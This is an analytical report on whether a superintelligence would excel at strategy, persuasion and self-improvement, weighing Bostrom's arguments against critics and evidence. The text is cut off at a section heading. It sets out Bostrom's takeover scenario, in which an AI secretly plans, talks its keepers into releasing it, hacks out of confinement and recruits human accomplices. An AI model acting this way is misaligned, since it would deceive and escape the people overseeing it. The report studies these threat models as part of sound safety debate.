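# Whether a superintelligence would excel at strategy, persuasion and improving itself, and what AI test results show about it

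## What Bostrom claimed and what would count as evidence

A superintelligence is an intellect far more capable than any human at almost everything minds do. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would surpass the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, it could design machines better than itself. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this scenario in *Superintelligence* (2014). In the sixth chapter he argued that a superintelligence, even one that began as software, could gain decisive abilities in planning, influencing people, improving its own intelligence and a few other fields, and could use them to take control of the world. He based this on humanity's dominance over other animals and the advantages of digital hardware over brains. Whether AI test results are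 relevant to his argument depends on exactly what he claimed.

Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of ...". The information scientist Sebastian Benthall called this wording provocative but fuzzy in *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of Bostrom's book. The definition does leave open, among other things, how the machine works and whether it has conscious experience. It excludes systems that excel in only one domain, such as the chess program Deep Fritz.

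Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. At ten thousand times human speed, it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing mind or organisation. A quality superintelligence thinks at least as fast as a person and is vastly smarter, by a margin at least as wide as the one between people and chimpanzees or elephants.

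In a later interview with Coda Story, Bostrom gave much the same definition and named scientific creativity, common sense and general wisdom among the fields in which a general superintelligence would exceed people. Including wisdom is surprising, because in the 2014 book he had treated it separately, describing it as getting the important things approximately right. He imagined an organisation that could run most kinds of business and invent most kinds of technology, but got a few of the largest questions wrong and collapsed. That organisation would still count as a collective superintelligence. So under the 2014 definition, great problem-solving ability does not guarantee good judgement about the biggest choices, which is a fair part of what people ordinarily mean by strategy.

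### The six superpowers

Bostrom listed tasks that would be important to master for an agent trying to take control of the world, rather than trying to place machine intelligence on a scale. He said that a system that sufficiently excels at one of these tasks has the corresponding superpower.

| Superpower | Skills it consists of | What a system would use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | AI programming, research on improving minds and collective reasoning | Raising its own intelligence |
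| Strategizing | Planning, forecasting, setting priorities | Reaching distant goals, overcoming intelligent opponents |
| Social manipulation | Modelling people, rhetoric, manipulation | Recruiting human support, talking its keepers into releasing it, swaying states and organisations |
| Hacking | Finding and exploiting security flaws | Escaping confinement, taking computers and money, hijacking infrastructure |
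| Technology research | Designing advanced technologies such as biotechnology and nanotechnology | Building weapons and surveillance systems, colonising space |
| Economic productivity | Intellectual work that earns money | Buying influence, services and hardware |

This report focuses on intelligence amplification, strategizing and social manipulation because Bostrom held that a system could start with either the first alone or the other two together, and then develop the full set of abilities he described.

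Bostrom's argument relies on indirect reach, meaning the abilities a system lacks now but could acquire by using the ones it has. He thought that an early self-improving AI might somewhat resemble the stereotype of the clever, awkward engineer, strong in mathematics and programming and weak in dealing with people, but he warned against assuming it would stay that way. *Superintelligence 8*, a 2014 reading-group guide to the chapter, explains that strong AI research skills might allow an AI to build its own social skills. A poor result in persuasion is therefore weak evidence against Bostrom if the same system is strong at AI research, because the persuasion could come later. This makes AI research skill more important to his argument than strategy or persuasion.

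Bostrom was less sure about systems that excel in some areas but not others. He thought building a machine with even one superpower would be about as hard as building general human-level AI. But he could imagine a vast number of human-like minds with enormous economic output and no special skill at strategy, or an AI that was good only at engineering. He left open whether a system could stay that way for long.

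Bostrom's four-stage takeover scenario shows when a superintelligence would use each ability. In the first stage, researchers build a "seed AI", which can improve its own intelligence but depends on them for most of the work. The second stage begins when the system becomes better at AI design than its programmers. Each improvement then makes it better at producing the next, which leads to an intelligence explosion, and the system uses intelligence amplification to develop the other five abilities. In the third stage, it prepares in secret. It uses strategizing to form a long-term plan, gains internet access or human helpers through social manipulation, can also escape confinement by hacking, and pays for computers and services through economic activity. In the fourth stage, it no longer needs secrecy and acts at full scale, perhaps starting with a strike that uses weapons from its own technology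 research. Bostrom meant the scenario as an illustration and cautioned against focusing on its details.

### A standard relative to everyone else

Bostrom counted skill at strategizing, social manipulation or hacking as a superpower only if it is high relative to the people on the other side, such as strategic rivals, the targets of influence or computer security experts. He set a more exact test for intelligence amplification, technology research and economic productivity, where the system must substantially exceed the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. *Superintelligence 8* applies this stronger test to all six abilities, which better fits Bostrom's corollary that at most one agent can hold a particular superpower at any given time. In this report, a cognitive superpower is an ability in which one system substantially exceeds the rest of civilisation combined.

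A contest between an AI and a person cannot establish that the AI has a superpower in Bostrom's sense. If a model changed more minds in conversation than any professional campaigner, it would have beaten the best individual. To have a superpower in social manipulation, it would have to outdo every party, advertiser, newspaper and government press office combined, and many of those could be using the same model.

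The standard for what counts as superhuman also changes. The forum post *Not all capabilities will be created equal* proposes a standard close to Bostrom's: "strategically superhuman" agents, which do better than the best groups of humans at real-world strategic action. One commenter objected that people with AI tools raise the standard, so AI might become arbitrarily powerful without ever meeting it. The post's author agreed this was possible but did not put much hope in it, since AI systems could adopt many of the same improvements that people do.

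A system could greatly exceed human performance without exceeding everyone else combined. If two superintelligences were equally able, neither would hold any superpower, though both might outclass every human strategist. Bostrom's takeover scenario avoids this difficulty by assuming a system that has no peers yet. How long the first system would remain without peers depends largely on how fast it improves, which is the main reason he gave for caring about the speed of an intelligence explosion.

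### Beyond benchmark performance

Much of the evidence about AI abilities comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. Bostrom doubted that such scores could settle much about a superintelligence. He wrote that even if someone could establish that a future AI had an IQ of 6,455, nobody would know what it could do. IQ scores are informative about people because researchers have data connecting them with success at school and at work. No such data exist for the AI, which might be a bundle of special-purpose algorithms that can solve test questions and not much else. This is a concern about construct validity, which is how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure.

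Bostrom recalled that several experts in the late 1950s expected a successful chess machine to reach the core of human intellect, because great play seemed to require abstract concepts, flexible plans and perhaps a model of the opponent's thinking. But a special-purpose algorithm on fast processors turned out to be enough, and such a program can only play chess. The experts had wrongly assumed that a machine must do a task the way people do it, and anyone who reads a machine's high score on a test designed for people is tempted to assume the same.

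The claim that an AI is good at something "beyond benchmark performance" can mean three different things, and an imagined debating test illustrates the differences. A language model, an AI system that produces text, argues assigned sides of two hundred motions in writing, and expert judges give it higher marks than human champions.

Success on new tasks of the same kind would mean that the model does as well on new debate motions, with other judges, or against an opponent with unfamiliar tactics. The model could fail here if its training data contained the old motions along with good answers to them, or if it had learned the preferences of one panel of judges. Testing it on new motions with a new panel would settle the question fairly easily.

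It is harder to find out whether a high debating score predicts that the model has a different kind of ability, such as negotiating a contract, planning a two-year campaign, or writing code that trains a better model. These tasks might draw on some of the same abilities as debating, or they might have little in common with it. Researchers need results on both tasks to find out, and a pattern that holds among people may not hold among machines. *Superintelligence 8* lists an open question of this sort, whether one can get agents that are good at predicting economies but not astronomical events. Researchers use the word generalisation for success on tasks that differ from those in a system's training or earlier tests. This covers both new debating motions and contract negotiation, so saying only that a model generalises leaves open how different the new tasks can be.

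A model's effect on the world is separate from its skill at debate or negotiation. In a real dispute over a housing law, for example, it would have an effect if voters or legislators changed their minds, still held the new view some weeks later, after the other side had answered, and acted on it. Voters can ignore arguments that debate judges have to consider, so a model could debate unfamiliar motions and negotiate well without changing any votes. A mediocre debater that runs in millions of conversations at once might also shift an election that a champion debater could not, but this would be evidence of low cost and wide distribution more than of skill.

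### Ability and power

Bostrom's chapter claims that a superintelligence would have these abilities and that having them would give it power over people and events. Readers often conflate the two claims. *Superintelligence Safety* (2019), a paper that treats AI safety as a problem in requirements engineering, restates the chapter as a claim about ability, listing things at which a superintelligence could excel. An argument map of the book from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, combines both claims in a single premise labelled "Superpower", which states that a superintelligence has "the cognitive and physical means" to bring any resources on Earth under its control. An objection to either claim then looks like an objection to both.

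Benthall treated the link between intelligence and power separately from self-improvement. He provisionally accepted that a system with sufficient intelligence relative to others will have a "decisive strategic advantage", Bostrom's term for a technological lead large enough for complete world domination. But he questioned whether a system could become so intelligent by modifying itself. In a review quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis disputed the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power.

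The claim about ability is nearly true by definition. An intellect that greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains of interest will almost certainly exceed them in strategy and persuasion, if those are among the domains. It is unclear whether anything could greatly exceed the best human performance in these two domains, and whether higher test scores mean that AI systems are getting closer to such an intellect. Test results can provide evidence on both questions.

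No definition settles the claim about power. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, traced humanity's collective power to mental abilities used in combination with culture and technology that people partly inherit and partly create. On that account, a brilliant planner with no tools, money or allies could do very little. Bostrom thought a superintelligence would need few such resources. In his view, its power lies in its brain, not its hands, and one pliable human accomplice would probably be enough to get it through the covert stage.

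The discussion under *Not all capabilities will be created equal* was about the same point. A commenter said that a small agent on a laptop without much money couldn't do much, but conceded that a system with better strategy than people and $10 billion could do a fair bit of damage. The post's author replied that the definition already includes resources, because it concerns action in a particular situation, so an AI sealed inside a perfect simulation has no strategic power at all. This is a sensible way to define a danger, but it makes the ability harder to test, since the same system would pass or fail depending on how much money it had.

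### The kinds of evidence

Only theoretical arguments extend to a superintelligence, because they start from general premises about minds and the world, and they are only as good as those premises. Mathematical models of self-improvement make the assumptions explicit and show which quantity decides the outcome, but someone still has to measure that quantity. Statistics on test scores can show whether systems that do well on one benchmark also do well on others. Controlled experiments can identify causes, but usually over short periods and in simplified settings. Observing AI in use shows its effects in the world directly, but many causes act at once. Expert judgement covers questions that nobody can yet measure. Bostrom, who reported surveys of AI researchers in the book, warned of their small samples, their selection biases and the unreliability of subjective opinion.

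No superintelligence exists to observe, so every measurement comes from a weaker system, and applying it to a superintelligence requires an assumption. A present system's success at a task shows that machines can do it, and a more capable successor very probably can too. A failure is weaker evidence, because the successor may succeed. The exception is a failure caused by something outside the system, such as voters who will not listen to anyone or an experiment that takes a year however clever its designer is.

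## Arguments from human dominance and from the advantages of digital minds

Bostrom made three arguments. The first compares people with other animals, the second compares computers with brains, and the third is the argument from indirect reach. Numbering the premises makes it easier to see which steps his critics reject.

### Human dominance

Bostrom began from the observation that other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws, while people have cleverer brains. The fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas. In full, the argument runs:

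1. Humans control the planet to a degree that no other species does.
2. They owe this control to mental abilities only modestly greater than those of other apes.
3. Machine intelligence allows far larger changes in size, speed and design than the ones that separate humans from other apes.
4. Larger changes of this kind bring larger gains in power.
5. Therefore a superintelligence would have far more power than humans.

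Davis (2014), in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, disputed the fourth premise. He accepted that a comparatively small increase in brain size and complexity came with a spectacular gain in human power, but pointed out that a much larger increase earlier, in the animals from which humans descend, had no such effect. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to be to people what people are to mice. Davis asked what would follow if it were instead what an elephant is to a mouse, since elephants have far bigger brains than mice but do not rule over them.

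Bostrom's own figures support Davis's argument. A human brain is about three and a half times the size of a chimpanzee's but only a fifth the size of a sperm whale's. Across species, power therefore stays flat for a long stretch and then rises steeply in one lineage, rather than following a smooth curve with brain size, and one steep rise can't show what happens further along.

Some evidence suggests that the rise began early. Faurby, Silvestro and colleagues (2020), in *Brain expansion in early hominins predicts carnivore extinctions in East Africa*, studied 279 fossil finds from 88 carnivore species over four million years. In that time, the brains of hominins (humans and their extinct close relatives) grew from under 500 to around 1,500 cubic centimetres. Carnivores heavier than 21 kg died out faster as hominin brains grew, while the extinction rate of smaller ones stayed constant. Forest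 loss also fitted the fossil record, and it tracked brain size so closely that the team could not separate the two causes using the fossils alone. The team then looked at carnivores in present-day Africa and at fossils from North America, and concluded that only hominins could plausibly explain the pattern. It suggested that hominins first caused extinctions by scavenging and by driving predators off their kills.

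However, climate also had a considerable effect in the same period. Cantalapiedra, Lazagabaster and colleagues (2026), in *Lower speciation, not higher extinction, drove African megaherbivore diversity collapse*, modelled 396 species of African hoofed animals and their relatives over 23 million years. Herbivores above one tonne were already in decline some four million years ago, before any hominin could hunt them. The team attributed this to a low rate of new species among the largest animals, which a drying climate lowered further in some lineages. The two results are compatible, because hominins could have stolen carcasses long before they were able to kill elephants. Even if Faurby and colleagues are right, their result concerns growth within the human line and does not explain Davis's earlier and larger increase.

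The best reply to Davis is about digital hardware rather than fossils. *Davis on AI capability and motivation* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with AI risk, points out that such hardware allows much larger gaps than the one between elephants and mice. Evolution could not easily have produced such gaps, so their absence in nature is weak evidence about machines. This reply is fair, but it also makes the dominance argument much weaker. If differences among animals are a poor guide to the difference between AI and people, then so is the difference between chimpanzees and people. That leaves the claim about digital hardware, which needs its own argument.

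### Individual intelligence or shared knowledge

Katja Grace objected to the second premise, about where human control came from. In AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), she compared Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American of this century. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob's power comes mostly from the intelligence of the generations between them, who shared what they learned and built ways of working together. On this view, a machine only as clever as a person, and cut off from that knowledge and cooperation, would be about as powerful as Alice.

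Grace also argued that intelligence brings only modest advantages within a society. By her figures, people with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. The Manhattan Project still took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the famously brilliant John von Neumann among them. Someone twice as clever as everybody else, she argued, gets a larger share of the technology everyone can buy, not technology that is twice as good. She answered the objection that humans are too alike for such comparisons to reveal much by pointing to chess, where the gap between the best and worst human players is about as large as the gap between an amateur and random play. But she took part of that estimate from guesses on a chess forum, and one board game is weak evidence for a claim about ability in general.

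Bostrom, too, had given culture a large role, writing that humans accumulate information over generations far better than any other species and that more people meant more ideas. He and Grace differ over what a further gain in intelligence would add once a culture exists.

A commenter on *Superintelligence 8* noted that early humans spread over the whole planet and chimpanzees did not. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* uses genetic evidence to reconstruct the population histories of 139 living species of large animals. It attributes their decline to the spread of *Homo sapiens* more than to climate, and estimates that their total biomass fell by 92 to 95% over the past 50,000 years. Most of that period came before farming, but these people already had fire, language and hunting methods that they learned from their elders. The finding is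 therefore evidence that a small stock of culture can have large effects, and it can't show what intelligence would have done without culture.

Grace gave the best reply to her own objection. An AI can read much of what humanity has written down, and she guessed that AI systems would easily beat people at extracting knowledge and at coordinating. That would leave them in a better position than the comparison with Alice suggests. But she noted that some knowledge exists only in habits, or in the layout of a factory whose owner couldn't explain it. She also noted that a person draws on society's power through a job, legal rights, pay and other people's willingness to listen, and that people could deny an AI all of these.

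She expected only an entity on the scale of a society to achieve as much as a society does. Software might reach that scale, since anyone can copy it.

### The advantages of digital minds

The second argument starts from engineering:

1. Digital minds can run faster than brains, and they allow copying, memory sharing, coordination and editing that biology does not.
2. An AI of roughly human ability could use these advantages to do more and better thinking about strategy, persuasion and research.
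3. More and better thinking keeps improving performance at these tasks well past the human level.
4. Therefore such an AI would become far better at them than people are.

Bostrom listed ten advantages in a passage that AI Impacts reprinted as *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor runs at about two billion cycles a second. Signals in the brain travel at 120 metres a second or less, while optical links carry signals at the speed of light. People hold four or five items in working memory at once, and computers have no comparable limit. Software can quickly make exact copies of itself, whereas children are born knowing nothing their parents learned. A billion copies could pool their memories every hour if they stored them in a common format. Copies with a common goal would avoid the conflicting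 aims that slow down human organisations. Changes are also much easier to try out in software than in living tissue.

The hardware figures compare individual components rather than whole minds. A processor's clock is ten million times faster than a neuron, but as Bostrom noted, the brain makes up for slow neurons by running enormous numbers of them at once. How fast an AI thinks depends on how much computation each thought takes, which can't be worked out from clock speeds alone.

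Davis doubted that speed matters much, because a machine that runs a tenth as fast as another can do everything the faster one can, given ten times as long. MIRI replied that saving time is the ability Bostrom worried about. A scientist who thought a million times faster than a person would get through about 115 years of thinking in an hour. MIRI is right where there is an opponent, who won't wait for the slower machine to finish. MIRI conceded, though, that a discovery that requires a new particle accelerator would take as long as the accelerator takes to build.

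### What 10,000 copies would add

Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of an AI that thinks as well as a capable human strategist, and each copy runs at 50 times human speed. In a calendar year they supply 10,000 × 50 = 500,000 person-years of thought. If a person-year means 2,000 working hours, the figure is over two million, because the copies work around the clock. If an opponent takes a week to answer a move, each copy has the equivalent of nearly a year to prepare the next one.

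The figure of 500,000 measures how much thinking gets done, so it does not mean that the strategist would be 500,000 times as good. The quality of a plan has no agreed unit. Ten thousand people who cannot see the flaw in a plan may still miss it after fifty years. *Superintelligence 5*, another guide from the 2014 reading group, makes a similar point with the simple task of finding a fact on the internet. One person working at ten times the speed finds it ten times sooner, but ten people searching side by side finish only a bit sooner than one.

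Some thinking also has to happen in order, because each step depends on the last. Amdahl's law, a standard formula in computing, gives the speedup from dividing a task among workers. If a fraction *s* of the work must happen in sequence, *N* workers finish 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*) times faster than one. With a tenth of the work in sequence, 10,000 copies are only about 10 times faster than one copy. Since each copy runs at 50 times human speed, the whole group is about 500 times faster than one person, rather than 500,000 times. The formula leaves out the time copies spend explaining things to each other and waiting for people outside the group to respond.

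Identical copies also make the same mistakes. Suppose 10,000 copies forecast a rival's behaviour and someone averages their answers. If their errors were independent, the average's typical error would be 1% of a single copy's. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of 0.5, it is about 71%, and adding more copies barely reduces it. Human groups gain from members who know different things and approach a problem differently. *Superintelligence 5* notes that a single fast system could vary its approach too, but someone would have to design that variety in, and hourly memory sharing tends to reduce it.

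A commenter there used four lists of important advances to calculate that advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, so that adding scientists seemed to achieve almost nothing. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. The measure is also suspect, because people who compile lists of great advances tend to choose a few per generation however many there were. Still, the calculation is a reason not to assume that doubling the number of researchers doubles the results, in AI research or elsewhere.

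By Bostrom's standard for a superpower, 500,000 person-years is not very much. Eight billion people live eight billion person-years every year, so the copies would add less than a hundredth of one per cent. To surpass humanity, they would have to concentrate on one goal or use their numbers to produce better thinking. Grace described a case where only the quality of thinking matters. If no human can solve a certain problem, then all of humanity can't solve it either, and the first AI that can has overtaken everyone at once. The most direct way for the copies to reach that point would be to design a better AI.

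### Indirect reach

The third argument allows a system to start out poor at strategy and persuasion:

1. An AI system becomes better than people at AI research.
2. AI research can produce systems with any mental skill that people have, and with more of it.
3. The system can obtain whatever that research requires.
4. Therefore it could give itself superhuman skill at strategy and persuasion.

The second premise is plausible, since human researchers have already built systems with many skills the researchers lack. The third is harder to judge, because the steps differ in what they require from outside the computer.

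| Step | What it involves | Data or feedback from the world |
|---|---|---|
| Gather examples | Speeches, negotiations, campaigns and histories, with their results | Little where good records exist, much where nobody recorded who changed their mind or why a plan failed |
| Design the training method | Reasoning and programming | None |
| Train the new system | Running the program at scale | None beyond computers, electricity and the money for them |
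| Check persuasion | Measuring people's views before a conversation, after it and some weeks later | Real people, or a simulation that someone has checked against them |
| Check strategy | Carrying out plans against rivals and seeing who does better | Real outcomes, often after months or years, or a simulation that someone has checked |
| Keep up with opponents | Adjusting as audiences grow wary and rivals change course | A continuing supply |

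An AI researcher can find out within minutes whether a program runs, which makes programming a good skill to start from, but there is no such quick check for a five-year plan. Persuasion falls between the two, since conversations are short and a system with millions of users could learn from many of them. It could also learn a lot from written records. Davis remarked that a master manipulator needs to understand well what people consider moral, and he assumed that an advanced AI could learn this from biographies on the web.

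A very capable researcher would need fewer examples and build better simulations. But a simulated voter is only as accurate as the data used to build it, and a system that trains against a faulty simulation learns to exploit the faults. So indirect reach is a strong argument that a system would acquire the skills it lacks, but a weaker argument that it would do so quickly or in secret.

James Fodor questioned whether one skill leads to the others. In *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018), he objected that Bostrom never settles what intelligence is and uses the word in three senses: the ability to do most or all human mental tasks, a single measurable quantity of general mental effectiveness, and skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He thought runaway self-improvement makes sense if intelligence is a single quantity that feeds its own growth, but the full set of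 superpowers makes sense only for a system that already has the whole range of human abilities. He saw no reason why a system merely good at planning should also be able to do science or manipulate people. In his view, no single meaning makes every stage of Bostrom's argument likely.

A commenter answered that the single quantity is a distraction, because an AI could improve several abilities at once. MIRI had earlier quoted a version of the argument by the philosopher David Chalmers that doesn't mention intelligence. Chalmers supposed that systems better at programming can create systems that are better still, and that programming ability correlates with various reasoning abilities, which would then grow along with it. This version avoids the ambiguity, but its conclusion about reasoning abilities depends on the correlation. MIRI listed as an open question whether other abilities would keep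 pace or "lag far behind".

Fodor's criticism therefore succeeds against the claim that intelligence automatically brings skill in strategy and persuasion. It is weaker against indirect reach, where the system builds each skill deliberately. Each skill then requires its own data and testing, so a system could advance quickly in one while it waits for test results in another.

### Yudkowsky and Soares

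Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of MIRI, restated the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their main claim, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), is that if superhuman AI is built, people will by default lose control of it. To answer the complaint about definitions, they describe intelligence by what it does, which is predict and steer. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, part of the book's online material, compares intelligence to an engine. A rocket motor and a hamster's muscles have almost nothing in common inside, but both turn other forms of energy into motion.

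They admit that this is not a formal definition and that they can't quantify how hard different challenges are. As evidence from human history that generality is real, *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, from the same material, argues that humans can't have been born knowing how to build skyscrapers and moon rockets, because their distant ancestors never dealt with either. This is a good but limited answer to Fodor, since it shows that abilities that evolved for other purposes led at least once to very different skills. But Grace's objection applies here too, because no individual worked out how to reach the moon. It took a society with centuries of accumulated physics, and engineers who had seen many rockets explode. In *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call what produced civilisation a "poorly-understood combination of abilities", and nobody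 can be sure that an AI has this combination without knowing what it includes.

Reviewers were divided on how much of this to accept. Lawfare's reviewer praised the book's logic and prose but judged its central thesis unproven. The reviewer thought the book left three questions open, including whether an AI with goals hostile to people would succeed in overthrowing them. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* describes Yudkowsky as hard to dismiss and splits the argument into three steps, but finds it unconvincing.

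### Which premises are empirical

The speeds of processors and signals are established engineering facts, but the other main premises are open empirical questions. Humans came to dominate only once, and fossils and genomes can narrow the explanations but cannot separate the effect of intelligence from that of culture. No one can yet observe whether power keeps growing with intelligence beyond the human level.

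Researchers can test the remaining premises on current AI systems. They can vary how many copies of a system run or how long each copy thinks, and measure how much the resulting plans, arguments or experiments improve. They can check whether systems that do better at programming also do better at persuasion and strategy. They can also ask a system strong at AI research to train a better negotiator, and count how many real negotiations the training requires.

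## Arguments that the world limits what intelligence can achieve

The case from digital hardware applies only to tasks where more and better thinking keeps improving performance well past the human level. Noughts and crosses is not such a task. Any child who has learned it can draw every game, so a superintelligence could do no better than draw against that child. If strategy and persuasion have a similar limit, a superintelligence would be hardly better at them than a skilled person.

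The objection holds only if there is a ceiling and people are already close to it. Chess has a ceiling, perfect play, but people turned out to be some way below it. Scott Alexander's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) says that a computer first beat the human champion in 1997, when a one-pawn handicap still put people back ahead. The best programs can now give up about 2.4 pawns. Comparing human players with one another would not have shown how much better than them it was possible to play.

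### Chaos and the forecasting horizon

Strategy depends partly on forecasting, and some systems are hard to forecast because they are chaotic, meaning that a small error in measuring their present state grows exponentially. Suppose the error in a temperature forecast doubles every day, and the forecast becomes useless once it is off by 5 degrees. If thermometers are accurate to 0.01 degrees, the error has to grow 500-fold to reach that point. That takes about nine doublings, so the forecast is useful for about nine days.

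If the thermometers were a thousand times more precise, the forecast would last about ten days longer, or about nineteen days in total, because a factor of 1,000 is about ten doublings (2¹⁰ = 1,024). A million-fold improvement would add twenty days, and a billion-fold one thirty. In general, a forecast lasts *d* × log₂(*E*/*e*) days, where *d* is the number of days errors take to double, *e* is the starting error and *E* is the largest tolerable error.

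The example already assumes a perfect model of the atmosphere, so thinking harder about the same readings would not improve the forecast. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, similarly argues that even an enormous increase in computing power lets us predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead.

This limit applies to details more than to averages. In another post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander noted that nobody can predict the weather six months ahead, but that six-day forecasts have improved greatly since 1990 and forecasters can tell months ahead whether a big El Niño is coming. He accepted that there is a limit, but thought it unclear whether the best current forecasts are close to it or far short of it. The limit is even harder to locate in politics and war, because nobody can measure how fast errors grow in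 forecasts of an election or an alliance, as meteorologists can for the weather.

### Barak and Edelman on long plans

In *AI will change the world but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman used chaos to argue against superhuman strategy in particular. They distinguished work that people can judge on its own merits, such as a program or a bridge design, from strategies that nobody can assess with confidence until someone has carried them out. In their sense, choosing shares for next week is a short-term goal and maximising a company's value over ten years is a long-term one.

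They expected AI to surpass people in many creative and technical fields, including software engineering and hacking, but argued that its advantage shrinks as the planning horizon lengthens. They concluded that "an AI engineer will be much more useful than an AI CEO". In their view, planning further ahead at first takes more skill and data, but past some point the system being modeled becomes unpredictable, and a rule of thumb does as well as the most sophisticated model.

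They also argued that, because future people will have AI tools, the relevant comparison is between people using short-term AI systems and an AI that sets its own long-term strategy. They imagined two firms, one run entirely by AI and the other with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and saw no strong reason to expect the all-AI firm to win.

As evidence, Barak and Edelman cited scores from Swedish army entrance tests. Men in professions such as medicine, law and engineering had higher cognitive scores than chief executives and politicians. They reasoned that if quick processing of information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers. A commenter gave the good reply that a job that also requires charm, luck and connections will go to people who have some mixture of these and intelligence, so their average test score will be lower even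 if extra intelligence helps at every level. The Swedish scores also come only from humans, so they can't show what would be gained from intelligence far beyond the human range.

They also argue that long plans are hard to learn by trial and error. If each step of a plan has some chance *p* of leading to a dead end, a plan of *H* steps avoids them all with probability (1 − *p*)ᴴ. With *p* at 5%, a ten-step plan succeeds 60% of the time and a hundred-step plan 0.6% of the time, so a system practising long plans would almost never find out what success requires. A company also can't return to an earlier point and try a different decision, as a chess program can with its moves. This is a serious obstacle to training a strategist by trial and error, but a less serious one for a system that learns from history books or combines many shorter skills it has already practised.

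The weakest part of Barak and Edelman's case is its reliance on a human chief executive advised by AI. They suggested that people could benefit from an AI's reasoning without matching it, because checking a solution is usually easier than finding one. That is true of proofs and programs, but they had defined long-term strategies as plans that nobody can check in advance, so a human leader would often have to take the AI's plan on trust. Their footnote on chess also weakens their case. Teams of people and chess programs beat programs alone in the 1990s and 2000s, but such tournaments seem to have died out, presumably because the human partner no longer adds anything.

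### Acting without a forecast

A strategist can manage without a forecast by acting, watching what happens and adjusting, much as a thermostat keeps a house at 20 degrees by measuring the temperature and correcting it. Chaos makes this harder only if events move faster than the strategist can respond, and an AI that thinks fifty times faster than its opponent has more time to respond.

A strategist can also choose plans that work in many futures. Money, allies and spare computers are useful almost whatever happens. Vanessa Kosoy, commenting on Barak and Edelman's essay, objected that the mathematics of chaos applies to systems confined to a limited range of states, while resources and technology can keep growing for a very long time. One of the two replied that a simple baseline predicts such growth about as well as anything can, and that the rest is noise. That may be right for the economy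 as a whole, but a simple baseline doesn't predict which company or country will own the growth. Another commenter thought a superintelligence with no advantage in long plans would just make short ones, such as using its engineering skill to break into computer networks. Barak and Edelman had already granted that AI might excel at hacking.

These replies show that skill is still useful when events are unpredictable, but not that a superintelligence would find much better robust plans than people do, since people already know to get money and allies.

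A strategist also only needs to do better than its rivals, which a limit on absolute accuracy still allows. Suppose an AI makes the better choice in 52% of its encounters with a rival, and the encounters are independent and equally important. Over a thousand encounters, it comes out ahead about 89% of the time. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Alexander described a start-up founder whose AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. Alexander attributed such profits partly to speed and diligence, because an AI can bet on hundreds of markets a week. The founder didn't expect to repeat the result, because his AI had taken the easy money and people with similar systems had begun to compete for the rest.

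Small advantages add up like this only over many encounters. A coup or a war may depend on two or three decisions, and then a 2-point advantage makes little difference.

### Intelligence, capability and power

The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a broader argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades while people stayed in control. They consider intelligence too poorly defined to place species or machines on a single scale, and replace it with capability, which is roughly what a system can do, and power, which is the ability to modify one's environment. Like Grace, they attribute the power of modern people more to knowledge and technology than to biology.

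Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably increase indefinitely. They disagree with Bostrom about what follows, because they think people can stop capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power, for instance by limiting their access and monitoring what they do. They also see no useful sense in which an AI is more intelligent than people who work with AI. This argument resembles Barak and Edelman's comparison of the two firms, and has the same weakness wherever the people only approve what the AI proposes.

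Narayanan and Kapoor think AI can far exceed people in relatively few real-world mental tasks. In many others, they argue, chance makes some error unavoidable, and people are already close to that limit. They made a testable prediction about two such tasks. They predicted that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". They expected this to hold particularly for teams of humans, and especially if the humans have simple automated tools.

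An AI would not contradict the prediction by forecasting better than the average person, by only matching the best teams, or by changing people's opinions when they have nothing to lose. Narayanan and Kapoor criticised an earlier set of persuasion tests because the people tested had little or nothing at stake. Some tests only asked people whether they believed a claim, and in others the most they stood to lose was a £20 bonus, which they could give to charity.

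They also left two points open. The first is how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses, such as poor calibration (stating probabilities that don't match how often things happen) and limited patience. For example, it is unclear whether it counts if an AI persuades more people only because it never gets tired. The second is what "against their own self-interest" means. The victim of an investment fraud loses money but believes the investment is a good one. If such cases count, ordinary fraudsters already succeed at the task, and the question is whether an AI could do it much better.

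### Whether people are near the ceiling in persuasion

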